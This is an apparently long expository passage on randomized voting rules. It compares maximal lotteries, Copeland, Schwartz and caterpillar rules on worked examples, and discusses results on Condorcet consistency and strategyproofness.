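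The bipartisan set also excludes every covered candidate. A candidate y covers x if y beats both x and every candidate that x beats. Suppose p gives x some probability, and let p′ be the lottery that moves this probability to y. Against any candidate that p might draw, y does at least as well as x, and it does strictly better against x itself, which y beats and x only ties. So p′ has a positive expected margin over p, and p was not maximal.

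These exclusions can be large. In the seven-team round robin, the Schwartz rule gives teams a to e a chance of 1/5 each. But a covers d, because a beats d and every team that d beats (e, f and g). Similarly, b covers e. The unweighted maximal lottery gives a, b and c one third each, since these three form a cycle and every other team loses to at least two of them. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) reports that in large tournaments with random results, the top cycle contains every team, while the bipartisan set contains only half of them.

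The weighted lottery can choose covered candidates. In the six-candidate example, c beats d, and it also beats a and e, the only two candidates that d beats. So c covers d, and in the same way a covers e and b covers f. The weighted lottery still draws only from d, e and f, because d's three-vote win over a counts for more than c's one-vote win over a. The same proof excludes x from the weighted lottery if some candidate beats x and also has at least as large a margin as x against every other candidate.

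### Ties leave room for choice

In the four-voter election with two ballots a b c, one ballot b c a and one ballot c a b, a beats b and b beats c, both by a margin of 2, while a and c tie. The three tests still apply, with z = 0. The test against a becomes −2 · p(b) ≥ 0, so b has no chance. The test against b becomes p(a) ≥ p(c), and the test against c always holds. Every lottery between a and c in which a's chance is at least one half is therefore maximal.

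At one end of this range a wins with certainty, as under the Schwartz rule. At the other end c has an even chance of winning although it beats nobody. The argument about the top cycle does not rule this out, because it requires members to beat every outsider. With ties, it applies to the Smith set, which is {a, b, c} here, but not to the Schwartz set, which is {a}. When the margins are unequal, the weighted version can give c more than an even chance. If a beats b by x and b beats c by y, then c's probability can be as high as x/(x + y), which is close to 1 when b only just beats c.

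A definite rule must therefore specify which maximal lottery to use when there are several. Brandl and colleagues require only that the choice be the same whenever the set of maximal lotteries is the same. Adding a fifth voter would leave only one maximal lottery, but which one depends heavily on that person's ballot. Any ballot with a above c makes a the Condorcet winner. The ballot b c a produces the five-voter election, in which a has a 3/5 chance, and the ballot c a b gives that 3/5 to c instead.

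### An urn that finds the lottery

A group can also approach a maximal lottery without collecting any rankings or solving any equations. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a procedure that needs only an urn and some labelled balls:

1. Fill the urn with balls that each carry the name of a candidate, in any proportions.
2. In each round, pick a voter at random, who draws two balls and chooses the preferred candidate. That candidate wins the round.
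3. Relabel the losing ball with the winner's name and put both balls back.
4. Once in a while, with a small probability r called the mutation rate, skip the vote and relabel one random ball with the name of a random candidate.

This works because, apart from mutations, a candidate's share of the balls tends to grow when its expected margin against a ball drawn from the urn is positive, and to shrink when that margin is negative. Take a three-cycle in which c beats a, b beats c and a beats b. When most balls carry the name a, c's share tends to grow. Once c is common, b's share tends to grow, and then a's. When the shares match the maximal lottery of the three-cycle, every candidate's expected margin is 0, so no share tends to grow or shrink.

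Without mutations, chance would eventually remove every label but one, and the urn would then never change. Mutations also draw the circling shares in towards the centre. Brandl and Brandt first study an idealised urn with infinitely many balls. They show that from any starting point it moves steadily towards a single resting point, which is close to a maximal lottery when r is small. They then prove that, with high probability, an urn with many balls stays close to the idealised path over any limited stretch of time, and they restart the comparison at the beginning of each stretch. So for any desired accuracy, if r is small enough and the urn has enough balls for that r, the urn stays near a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds. The long-run frequencies with which the candidates win rounds are then also close to a maximal lottery.

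In one simulation, 900 voters chose among three candidates, one of whom beat each of the others by 600 votes to 300. The urn held 50 balls, split almost equally among the candidates at the start, and the mutation rate was 0.02. From round 177 on, at least 90% of the balls carried the Condorcet winner's name in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had taken part by round 177. The number of voters does not affect the process, so nine million voters with the same proportions of rankings could have produced the same run. A larger, longer simulation of a symmetric three-cycle began with 5,000 balls that all had the same label, and the shares spiralled in towards one third each over 500,000 rounds.

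The method lets voters join, leave or change their minds, and a voter who cares only about the current round has an incentive to choose honestly. A voter who also cares about later rounds may gain by choosing dishonestly to influence what is in the urn. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so the winner of any given round may be a poor choice, and high accuracy may take a large urn and many rounds.

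If the whole electorate votes on each pair of balls and the majority decides, the urn approaches the unweighted maximal lottery instead. The proportional Copeland rule amounts to one round of this procedure with a single ball for each candidate. Relabelling the losers over repeated rounds moves the chances away from the Copeland scores.

### A short list is almost as good

A maximal lottery may spread its probability over many candidates, but *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) shows that a lottery over a short list can always do nearly as well. For any tolerance ε, there is a lottery over about π/(8ε²) candidates such that, for every candidate in the election, on average at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of the voters prefer that candidate to the one drawn. For a tolerance of five percentage points, about 157 candidates are enough, however many candidates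 and voters the election has.

The list consists of k candidates drawn from a weighted maximal lottery, with repeats allowed, and the new lottery picks one of these k draws at random. To see why this works, take one voter and lay the candidates out along a line from 0 to 1, from least to most preferred, with each candidate's segment as long as its probability in the maximal lottery. Drawing from the maximal lottery is then the same as picking a random point on the line. The probability that the voter prefers a given candidate to such a draw is the length of the line below that candidate's segment. For a random pick from the short list, the probability is the fraction of the k points that fall in that part of the line.

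The difference between these two numbers is at most the amount by which k random points depart from an even spread. By a classical result in statistics, the largest such departure anywhere along the line averages about √(π/(8k)). This covers all the candidates at once, so the calculation does not depend on how many there are. Averaging over the voters shows that some set of k draws has an error no larger than this, and setting the error equal to ε gives the length of the list.

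The argument depends on each voter having a ranking. In zero-sum games in general, the number of options needed for a good approximation can grow with the logarithm of the number available. Charikar and colleagues trace this to tournaments in which every small group of competitors has an outsider who beats all of its members. A lottery over such a group is certain to lose a majority vote to that outsider. The unweighted game is of this kind, so the bound on the length of the list holds only for the weighted version.

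## What does each rule do with the same four-candidate cycle?

Suppose three voters rank four candidates. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, d, c; voter 2 ranks them b, d, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b, d. Without d, these are the ballots a b c, b c a and c a b of the Condorcet paradox. Every voter ranks d immediately below b, so d is like a slightly worse copy of b.

| Contest | Voter 1's choice | Voter 2's choice | Voter 3's choice | Result |
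|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| a against c | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |
| a against d | a | d | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| b against d | b | b | b | b wins 3–0 |
| c against d | d | d | c | d wins 2–1 |

Candidates a and b have two wins each, and c and d have one each. The top cycle is {a, b, c, d} because a beats b, b beats d, d beats c, and c beats a, so each candidate can reach every other through a chain of wins.

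In the graph, each candidate beats everyone below it in the order a, b, d, c, except that c beats a. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* calls a competitor in a's position the superman, because it beats all but one of the others, and a competitor in c's position the kryptonite, because it beats only the superman.

Up to renaming, this is the only four-candidate tournament in which every candidate wins and loses at least once. Each candidate then has one or two wins, and the wins add up to 6, so two candidates have two wins and two have one. Let a and b be the candidates with two wins, where a beats b. Then b must beat the other two candidates. One of those two beats the other, so call the winner d and the loser c. Candidate d's only win is over c, so d loses to a. Candidate c loses to b and d, so its one win must be over a.

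### Working out the lotteries

The top-score Copeland rule picks a or b with probability 1/2 each. The proportional Copeland rule divides each candidate's wins by the total of six, which gives a and b 2/6 each and the other two candidates 1/6 each. The Schwartz rule gives each candidate 1/4, because all four are in the top cycle.

The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each, which is also the solution of the three-cycle without d. Against each of those three, it wins by one vote, loses by one vote or ties, each with probability 1/3, so its expected margin is 0. Against d, the margins of a, b and c are 1, 3 and −1, which average 1. In the unweighted version they are 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3. No average is negative, so this lottery is maximal in both versions, and with three voters it is the only one.

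The iterative Condorcet rule and the voting caterpillar both depend on what happens among three candidates when the fourth is set aside. The iterative rule removes one candidate because nobody is undefeated at the start. The caterpillar sets aside the last candidate to enter, who then meets the winner of the other three. Each candidate has a 1/4 chance of being set aside.

| Set aside | The other three | Iterative Condorcet: winner | Caterpillar: winner |
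|---|---|---|---|
| a | b beats c and d | b | a, who beats b |
| b | a, c and d form a cycle | a, c or d, 1/3 each | a with 1/3, b with 2/3 |
| c | a beats b and d | a | c, who beats a |
| d | a, b and c form a cycle | a, b or c, 1/3 each | a, b or d, 1/3 each |

In the caterpillar's second row, for example, b is equally likely to meet a, c or d, and it loses to a but beats c and d. With each row weighted by 1/4, candidate a's total is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12 under both procedures. These totals match the probabilities Altman and Kleinberg give for this tournament, which appear in the last two rows below.

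| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional Copeland | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Schwartz | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Maximal lottery, unweighted and weighted | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Voting caterpillar | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

### Why only some rules exclude d

All three voters prefer b to d, so if a rule gives d any probability, moving that probability to b would please every voter. Four of the six rows in the table give d some probability.

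Because every voter prefers b to d, b covers d in the majority graph, meaning that b beats d and every candidate d beats. This follows because any voter who prefers d to a third candidate also prefers b to that candidate. Here d beats only c, and b beats c too. The top-score Copeland rule never picks a covered candidate, because the candidate that covers it has all its wins and at least one more. The maximal lotteries exclude d because a party in the game would do at least as well by naming b, whatever its rival named.

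The other rules reward d for beating c, which b also does. The proportional rule gives d credit for that win directly, and the Schwartz rule admits d because d can reach b by a chain of three wins, through c and a. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note that an uncovered candidate can reach every rival in at most two steps, so the length of d's chain is a sign of weakness. Under the iterative rule, d wins only when b is eliminated first and a second, which leaves d alone with c. Under the caterpillar, d wins only when a and b play first, in either order, followed by c and then d. Each of these events has probability 1/12.

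A rule can use this kind of random elimination and still exclude d. Pennock and colleagues discuss one called Randomized King of the Hill. It elects an undefeated candidate if there is one. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, removes it together with everyone it beats, and repeats. If it picks a, only c remains, so c wins. If it picks b, only a remains, so a wins. If it picks c, then b and d remain and b wins. If it picks d, then a and b remain and a wins. The lottery is therefore 1/2 for a, 1/4 each for b and c, and 0 for d.

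The unanimous preference for b over d does not by itself affect the result under any of these rules. If voter 1 ranked d above b, the ballots would be a d b c, b d c a and c a b d. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker use this election, with different candidate names, in one of their proofs. Here b beats d by only two votes to one, and there is no candidate that every voter prefers to d. The majority graph still has the same arrows, so every rule in the table that uses only that graph returns the same lottery as before. So does the weighted maximal lottery, although b's margin over d has fallen from 3 to 1. Excluding d is harder to defend in this election, since voter 1 prefers d to b and voter 2 prefers d to a.

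### Why the top-score Copeland rule drops c

Under the top-score rule, a and b are joint winners and c has no chance, even though c beats a. Without d, a, b and c would each have one win and a one-third chance. Adding d gives a and b another win each and c a loss, so c no longer ties for the lead. No voter has changed their ranking of a, b and c, and d cannot win under this rule either.

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use the same graph to show two weaknesses of the rule. The first is this sensitivity to d, a near-copy of b. The second is that applying the rule again to its joint winners, a and b, selects a alone. A committee that broke the tie by a head-to-head vote would therefore elect a with certainty, although a majority prefers c to a.

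The proportional rule still lowers c's probability, but by less. Candidate c still has one win, but the number of contests has doubled from three to six, so its probability falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Candidate a keeps its 1/3 because its wins have also doubled.

Another way to score the candidates depends on whom each one beats. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein describe it with a table-tennis table where the winner stays on and plays a randomly chosen opponent next. In the long run, a holds the table 4/10 of the time, b 3/10, c 2/10 and d 1/10. Candidates c and d have one win each, but c holds the table twice as often because its win is over a, the strongest player. The caterpillar resembles a single pass of this process in which each player comes up only once.

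### Why maximal lotteries treat a, b and c alike

Maximal lotteries give c the same chance as a, although a has twice as many wins. A candidate's value in the game depends only on how it does against the candidates that the rival party might name. A sensible rival never names d, so it doesn't matter that a and b beat d while c loses to it. That leaves a, b and c in a symmetric three-cycle.

The probabilities are therefore a poor guide to strength, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein warn. In a larger version of the same graph, ten teams form a strict order of strength, except that the bottom team beats the top one. The second team covers every team from third to ninth, so the unweighted maximal lottery again gives one third each to the top team, the second team and the bottom team, although the bottom team has won only one of its nine matches.

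The other rules give the bottom team a smaller chance of winning. By Pennock and colleagues' formulas for this family of tournaments, its chance is 1/10 under the Schwartz rule and the caterpillar, and 1/45 under the iterative Condorcet rule. It is also 1/45 under the proportional Copeland rule, and zero under the top-score rule. The top team's chance is 22/45 under the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar, and 1/10 under the Schwartz rule.

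The bottom team wins the caterpillar whenever it enters last, because by then the top team has beaten everyone else. Under the iterative rule, it wins only if the random removals take out the other eight teams first, leaving the top team as its only rival. This difference also explains why c gets 1/4 from the caterpillar and only 1/6 from the iterative rule in the four-candidate election.

### Reversing the contest between a and c

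Now suppose voter 2, who ranks the candidates b, d, c, a, moves a from last place to third and votes b, d, a, c. Only the contest between a and c changes, and a now wins it by two votes to one. This removes the cycle, because each candidate now beats all those after it in the order a, b, d, c, and a is the Condorcet winner.

Every rule in the table except the proportional Copeland rule now elects a with certainty:

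- Candidate a has three wins and b has two, so a is the only top scorer.
- The top cycle is {a}, so the Schwartz rule has nobody else to draw.
- A party that names a can never lose the game, and any other choice loses to a, so both maximal lotteries put all their probability on a.
- The iterative Condorcet rule finds an undefeated candidate before it removes anyone.
- In the caterpillar, a wins its first match, wherever it enters, and every match after that.

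Candidate a's chance of winning rises to 1 under all of these rules. The smallest rise is from 1/2, under the top-score rule, and the largest is from 1/4, under the Schwartz rule. Every other candidate's chance falls to 0, including b's, even though b's results have not changed.

The proportional rule changes only the probability attached to the reversed contest, moving 1/6 from c to a, so their combined chance is unchanged. The new lottery gives 1/2 to a, 1/3 to b, 1/6 to d and nothing to c. Candidate a's 1/2 is the 2/m that this rule gives any Condorcet winner among m candidates. Candidate d still has a 1/6 chance, although all three voters rank it below b.

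### Why three candidates do not separate the rules

With three competitors and no ties, there are only two possible tournaments up to renaming. Either one competitor beats both others, or all three form a cycle. A Condorcet-consistent rule must choose the winner in the first case, and a neutral rule that uses only the majority graph must give each competitor one third in the second. All rules with these properties therefore return the same lotteries. The proportional Copeland rule also gives each competitor one third on the cycle, where each has one of the three wins, and differs only when there is a Condorcet winner.

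The four-candidate cycle lacks the symmetry of the three-cycle. Candidates a and b have equal scores, as do c and d, but a beats b and d beats c. Any renaming that preserves the arrows must therefore leave all four candidates in place, so neutrality does not require any two of them to have equal chances. There is no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency does not apply either, and the rules can give different results.

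Four competitors can form four different tournaments, and this is the only one that separates the Condorcet-consistent rules in the table. Two of the other three have an undefeated competitor. In the last, three competitors form a cycle and all beat the fourth, and every rule in the table that uses only the majority graph gives the three 1/3 each. Even the proportional Copeland rule does this, because each of the three has two of the six wins. The weighted maximal lottery gives equal thirds only when the three margins in the cycle are equal, so it can differ from the other rules even with three candidates, as in the five-voter election.

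## Is a Condorcet winner certain to win, and what does that certainty cost?

The top-score Copeland rule, the Schwartz rule and maximal lotteries are all Condorcet consistent, and each proof takes a few lines. Let x be a Condorcet winner among m candidates.

- Under the top-score Copeland rule, x has m − 1 points. Every rival lost to x and so has at most m − 2, which makes x the only top scorer.
- Nobody beats x, so {x} qualifies for the Schwartz set by itself. Any other qualifying group must contain x, because x beats all the other candidates. So {x} is the only minimal group, and the Schwartz rule has nobody else to draw.
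- If a lottery gives any probability to x's rivals, x has a positive expected margin over it, so it is not maximal. The only maximal lottery is therefore the one that elects x with certainty. This argument needs only the signs of x's margins, so it covers the unweighted version, the weighted version and the rest of Fishburn's family.

The proportional Copeland rule gives x only a 2/m chance of winning, which is its chance of being one of the two candidates drawn for a majority vote. That is 1/2 with four candidates and 1/5 with ten. The argument for accepting such a small chance depends on how voters behave when they can gain by lying.

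### A lie that pays

Suppose the honest rankings of three voters are a b d c, b d a c and c a b d. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, but voter 2 prefers both b and d to a. If voter 2 votes b d c a instead, c beats a by two votes to one, and the ballots produce the four-candidate cycle of the previous section. An honest ballot from voter 2 would elect a with certainty under all the rules below, and the lie has these results:

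| Rule | b or d wins (better for voter 2) | a wins | c wins (worst for voter 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Schwartz | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Maximal lottery, unweighted and weighted | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Voting caterpillar | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

Under the top-score rule, voter 2's lie changes the result from a certain win for *a* to an even chance of *a* or *b*. Since *b* is voter 2's favourite, the lie benefits voter 2 however strongly they feel about the candidates. Under the other rules, the lie is a gamble that some voters would take.

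Condorcet consistency applies to the ballots cast, which may not be honest. In this election, a single dishonest ballot under the top-score rule cuts the chance of the true Condorcet winner, a, to 1/2. The proportional Copeland rule gives a the same chance when everyone votes honestly.

Under the proportional rule, voter 2's lie only moves 1/6 of the probability from a to c, which voter 2 likes less. Whatever the other voters do, an honest ranking is a voter's best ballot under this rule, because whichever pair is drawn, the voter can do no better than support the one they prefer.

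### Strategyproofness and stochastic dominance

Defining strategyproofness for lotteries requires a rule for when a voter prefers one lottery to another, and the usual rule is stochastic dominance. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a voter if p gives at least as much probability as q to the voter's first choice, to their top two choices, to their top three, and so on down the ranking. Equivalently, p gives the voter at least as much expected utility as q under every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

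A rule is strategyproof if the lottery from a voter's honest ballot always dominates every lottery the voter could get by voting differently. This is demanding because many pairs of lotteries are not comparable. In the example above, a voter with utilities of 10 for b, 3 for a and 0 for c would gain from the lie under a maximal lottery, since the average of the three is 4⅓, which is more than the 3 from a. If a were worth 7, the average would be 5⅔, and the voter would lose. A rule is not strategyproof if a lie helps the voter under even one set of utilities.

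No Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof once there are three voters and three candidates. Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove this with only two sets of ballots:

1. Apply the rule to the Condorcet paradox, with ballots a b c, b c a and c a b. Some candidate must have a positive probability. Suppose it is a.
2. Now suppose that voter 1's honest ranking is a c b and the other two ballots are the same. Then c beats both a and b by two votes to one, so the rule must elect c with certainty.
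3. If voter 1 votes a b c instead, the ballots become those of step 1. Voter 1's favourite, a, now has a chance of winning that it lacked before, so the honest result does not dominate the result of the lie.

If the candidate with a positive probability in step 1 is b, the same argument works for voter 2 with the honest ranking b a c. If it is c, the argument works for voter 3 with the honest ranking c b a. The proof does not assume anonymity or neutrality. It extends to larger odd electorates because adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings changes no margin. With only two voters there is no conflict, because a Condorcet winner must then be the first choice of both.

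The lie in this proof works by creating a cycle, and any successful lie against a Condorcet winner must do the same. Voters who all prefer y to the Condorcet winner x already rank y above x on their honest ballots, and x still beats y, so they cannot make y the Condorcet winner by lying. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A Strategy-Proofness Characterization of Majority Rule*, call this the folk theorem and stress that it holds only if both the honest and the reported ballots have a Condorcet winner.

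### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that when voters rank the candidates without ties, every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. A unilateral scheme depends on only one voter's ballot. A duple scheme can elect only two fixed candidates, whatever the ballots.

The random ballot, also called the random dictatorship, draws one ballot and elects the candidate at the top, which makes it a mixture of unilateral schemes. The proportional Copeland rule is a mixture of duple schemes, one for each pair of candidates. Gibbard gave both, along with a coin toss between them, as "unattractive examples", and his theorem shows that all other strategyproof rules are much like them.

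Gibbard also showed that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is monotonic and swapping two neighbouring candidates on a ballot never changes the other candidates' probabilities. Without the second condition, a voter might be able to raise the total probability of their top three candidates by reordering those three. A voter who valued each of them at almost 1 and everyone else at almost 0 would then gain from the reordering.

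The theorem helps explain the 2/m figure. A unilateral scheme uses only one ballot, so it cannot detect a majority. A duple scheme can elect the Condorcet winner only if that candidate is in its pair, and a randomly drawn pair includes any given candidate with probability 2/m.

A candidate is dominated if every voter prefers the same other candidate to it. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with the corollary that, with at least three candidates, a strategyproof rule that never elects a dominated candidate must be a mixture of dictatorships. Such a rule cannot include a duple scheme, because a duple scheme elects one of its two candidates even when every voter prefers a third.

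The random ballot avoids dominated candidates, but it can give a Condorcet winner no chance. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a d b c, b d a c and c d a b. Candidate d beats each of the others by two votes to one, but nobody ranks it first, so the random ballot never elects it.

### Why no strategyproof rule guarantees more than 2/m

Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that with three or more voters and m alternatives, no strategyproof rule guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. They also prove that the proportional Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that reaches this bound.

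The proof starts with a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of at least α. It applies the rule under every possible renaming of the voters and candidates, translates the results back, and averages them. The averaged rule is still strategyproof and still guarantees α, and it is also anonymous and neutral, meaning that it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

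The next step uses a theorem that Salvador Barberà proved in 1979. Every anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule is a mixture of two types of scheme:

- In a point voting scheme, each of the n ballots carries 1/n of the probability and distributes it according to rank, with a higher place never worth less than a lower one. The random ballot gives the whole share to first place.
- In a supporting size scheme, each pair of candidates carries a parcel of 2/(m(m − 1)), which the two candidates divide according to how many voters prefer each. The proportional Copeland rule gives the whole parcel to the majority's choice.

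Under a supporting size scheme, a candidate can receive at most m − 1 full parcels, so its probability is at most 2/m. Point voting schemes do worse, because a candidate's probability depends only on its places on the ballots. With four candidates, suppose the ballots are a b c d, b c a d and c a b d. Rearranging the other candidates while keeping a in first, third and second place can give the ballots a b c d, b c a d and d a b c. Here a beats every rival by two votes to one, so its probability must be at least α. Its probability must be the same in the original election, because its places are the same. By symmetry, b and c must also each have probability at least α in the original election. Three candidates cannot each have more than 1/3, so α is at most 1/3, which is less than 2/4.

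A mixture of the two types therefore cannot exceed 2/m, and it reaches 2/m only if it puts no weight on point voting. The supporting size scheme must also give the whole parcel to any majority, however narrow, because a Condorcet winner might win every contest by the smallest possible margin. Only the proportional Copeland rule meets both conditions.

Other rules can also reach 2/m if neutrality is not required. For example, a committee could arrange the candidates in a circle, pick two neighbours at random and hold a majority vote between them. The Condorcet winner is in two of the m pairs of neighbours.

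### The chance that goes to dominated candidates

A guarantee for Condorcet winners also forces a strategyproof rule to give some chance to dominated candidates. Let β be the highest probability that a rule ever gives to one. With at least four candidates and five voters, Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that every strategyproof rule satisfies

β ≥ α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

The proof compares two elections under an anonymous and neutral mixture of the two types. In the first, every voter ranks a first and b second. Although a dominates b, b receives the points for n second places and m − 2 full parcels for its unanimous wins over the rest. In the second, no voter ranks the Condorcet winner x first, so x receives at most the points for n second places and m − 1 full parcels. So b's probability is at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) of x's. Since b's probability is at most β and x's is at least α, the inequality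 follows. The averaging step extends it to rules that are not anonymous or neutral.

For ten candidates and 101 voters, their formulas give:

| Rule | Lowest chance of a Condorcet winner | Highest chance of a dominated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chances for all candidates | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Chances proportional to Borda scores | 0.101 | 0.178 |
| Proportional Copeland | 0.200 | 0.178 |

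Among anonymous and neutral rules, only mixtures of the random ballot and the proportional Copeland rule meet the bound exactly. Choosing between the two with a fair coin would halve both figures in the last row. Allowing a small chance of a dominated winner doesn't help much. If a strategyproof rule for ten candidates never gives a dominated candidate more than a 1% chance of winning, it must put at least 90% of its weight on a random dictatorship.

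The proportional Copeland rule can also give results close to those of a draw with equal chances. Suppose that one of ten candidates beats all the others and that each of the other nine beats four rivals. The Condorcet winner has nine wins, but the candidate chosen has only five on average under the proportional rule, compared with 4.5 under an equal-chance draw. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, proves that as the number of candidates grows, no strategyproof rule can guarantee any fixed fraction above one half of the highest Copeland score. An equal-chance draw already guarantees one half.

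### A milder test of strategic voting

In the impossibility proof, a lie succeeds if it benefits the voter under some utilities consistent with their preferences. Weak strategyproofness is a milder requirement that rules out only lies that benefit the voter under all such utilities. A rule is weakly strategyproof if no voter can ever lie to obtain a lottery that strictly dominates the one they would get by voting honestly.

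Some Condorcet-consistent rules pass this test. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) studies rules that give each candidate a probability proportional to a score. A candidate's score must not fall when that candidate moves up a ballot, or change when two other candidates swap places. If a swap leaves the rising candidate's score unchanged, it must normally leave the falling candidate's unchanged too. If a lie raises the total of all the scores, the probability of the liar's favourite falls, because it was already at the top of the honest ballot and its score cannot have risen. If the lie lowers the total, the probability of the liar's last choice rises, because its score cannot have fallen. If the total stays the same, the highest-ranked candidate whose score changes must have lost points, so its probability falls. The new lottery therefore does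 not dominate the honest one in any of these cases.

One candidate may have an infinite score, so a rule can elect a Condorcet winner with certainty and otherwise use, for example, the fifth power of the Copeland scores. In the four-candidate cycle, this changes the scores from 2, 2, 1 and 1 to 32, 32, 1 and 1. The resulting rule is close to the top-score Copeland rule, and higher powers bring it closer.

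The protection is weak, however. In the three-voter election above, voter 2's lie under this rule would bring a 33/66 chance of a candidate better than a and a 1/66 chance of a worse one. Only that 1/66 chance keeps the lie from benefiting voter 2 under all utilities, so most voters in this position would still have good reason to lie. Under the top-score rule itself, there is no chance of a worse candidate, so the lie benefits voter 2 under all utilities.

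The Schwartz rule also fails the milder test. Suppose five voters cast the ballots a b e c d, c a b d e, e d b c a, d e a b c and c b a d e. Every contest ends three votes to two, and the majority graph is the same as that of teams a to e in the earlier round robin, so each candidate has a 1/5 chance of winning. If voter 1, whose honest ranking is a b e c d, swaps e and c, then c beats e. This reverses the only result that kept d and e in the top cycle, which shrinks to {a, b, c}, and each of these candidates now has a 1/3 chance. The probability that voter 1's first choice wins rises from 1/5 to 1/3, that one of their top two wins from 2/5 to 2/3, that one of their top three wins from 3/5 to 2/3, and that one of their top four wins from 4/5 to 1.

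Brandt and Lederer prove that a weakly strategyproof rule that picks uniformly at random from a set of candidates cannot both be Condorcet consistent and always exclude dominated candidates. They also show that no neutral, weakly strategyproof rule that uses only pairwise comparisons can always exclude dominated candidates. It is still unknown whether any other weakly strategyproof rule can be Condorcet consistent and always exclude them, but some Condorcet-consistent ones can keep the probability of choosing a dominated candidate below any positive limit.

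### How maximal lotteries resist lies about a Condorcet winner

Voters may also compare two lotteries by asking which is more likely to give them the better result when they draw a winner from each. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, uses this test to show that no voter can gain by lying under the unweighted maximal lottery when the honest ballots have a Condorcet winner. Suppose a is that winner and some voter lies:

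1. If the voter prefers y to a, the honest ballot already supports y against a, and a beats y all the same. The lie cannot add to y's support, so a still beats y.
2. Every candidate that beats a after the lie is therefore one that the voter likes less than a.
3. The new lottery is maximal for the reported ballots, so its draw is at least as likely to beat a as to lose to a.
4. So the draw is at least as likely to be worse than a, for this voter, as to be better.

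In the table of results for voter 2's lie, the maximal lottery gives a 1/3 chance of someone better than a and a 1/3 chance of someone worse. The lie benefits the voter under the other four rules. Hoang proves that the unweighted maximal lottery is the only rule based on the majority graph alone that elects Condorcet winners and always resists such lies. Brandl and colleagues extend this resistance to every maximal lottery rule in Fishburn's family. A strictly dominating lottery also wins the comparison of draws, so none of these lies can benefit the liar under all utilities either.

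The protection doesn't cover every voter, because this test doesn't account for how much a voter prefers one result to another. The voter with utilities of 10, 3 and 0 would still gain from the lie.

Hoang shows that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can stop groups of voters with different rankings from gaining by lying. In his example, with the candidates renamed, seven voters rank four candidates. One votes a b d c, one c a d b, one a d b c, two b d c a and two c d a b. Candidate d beats each rival by four votes to three. If the first two voters both move d to last place, d loses to b and to c. The maximal lottery then gives a, b and c 1/3 each, so each of these two voters has a 2/3 chance of getting a candidate they prefer to d. Hoang proves that groups cannot gain in this way when the voters' preferences follow a single left-to-right order of the candidates.

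### Lies when the majorities already form a cycle

Without a Condorcet winner, every maximal lottery rule can be manipulated. Brandl and colleagues prove this with the election a d b c, b d c a and c a b d from the previous section. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c 1/3 each. If voter 1 votes a d c b instead of a d b c, c beats b and the lottery gives a, c and d 1/3 each. This moves a 1/3 chance from voter 1's third choice, b, to their second choice, d, which is an improvement for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. Every margin in both elections is 1, so every rule in Fishburn's family gives the same lotteries.

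Voters can manipulate the weighted version even with three candidates. In the five-voter election with two ballots a b c, two b c a and one c a b, a has a 3/5 chance of winning. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) shows that if one of the b c a voters votes c a b instead, the chance of that voter's last choice, a, drops to 1/5, and the chance of the second choice, c, rises from 1/5 to 3/5.

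Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that with four or more candidates and an odd number of voters, at least five, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting preferences, as judged by the comparison of draws. With three candidates and no majority ties, a rule avoids this problem if it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise draws at random from all three.

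Brandl and colleagues prove that, under the weighted maximal lottery, some voter can gain by lying whenever an election has no weak Condorcet winner (a candidate that beats or ties with every other) and every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot. With three candidates, a large electorate can easily meet the second condition because there are only six possible rankings. Few elections with ten candidates would meet it, since there are more than 3.6 million.

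To measure how often manipulation is possible, Brandl and colleagues simulated elections with three to six candidates and an odd number of voters from 3 to 29. They treated sets of ballots that differed only in who cast which ballot as the same, and made every distinct set equally likely. For each combination of candidate and voter numbers, they drew 2,000 elections and tried every ballot that each type of voter could cast. They counted an election as manipulable if some voter could obtain a lottery that was better under all utilities.

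Under the weighted version, the share of manipulable elections quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner as the electorate grew. With five candidates, about a quarter of elections drawn in this way have no Condorcet winner. Under the unweighted version, tested with five candidates, the share of manipulable elections was much lower and fell as the electorate grew. One voter can change the unweighted lottery only by reversing or tying a contest, and few contests in a large electorate are close enough for that.

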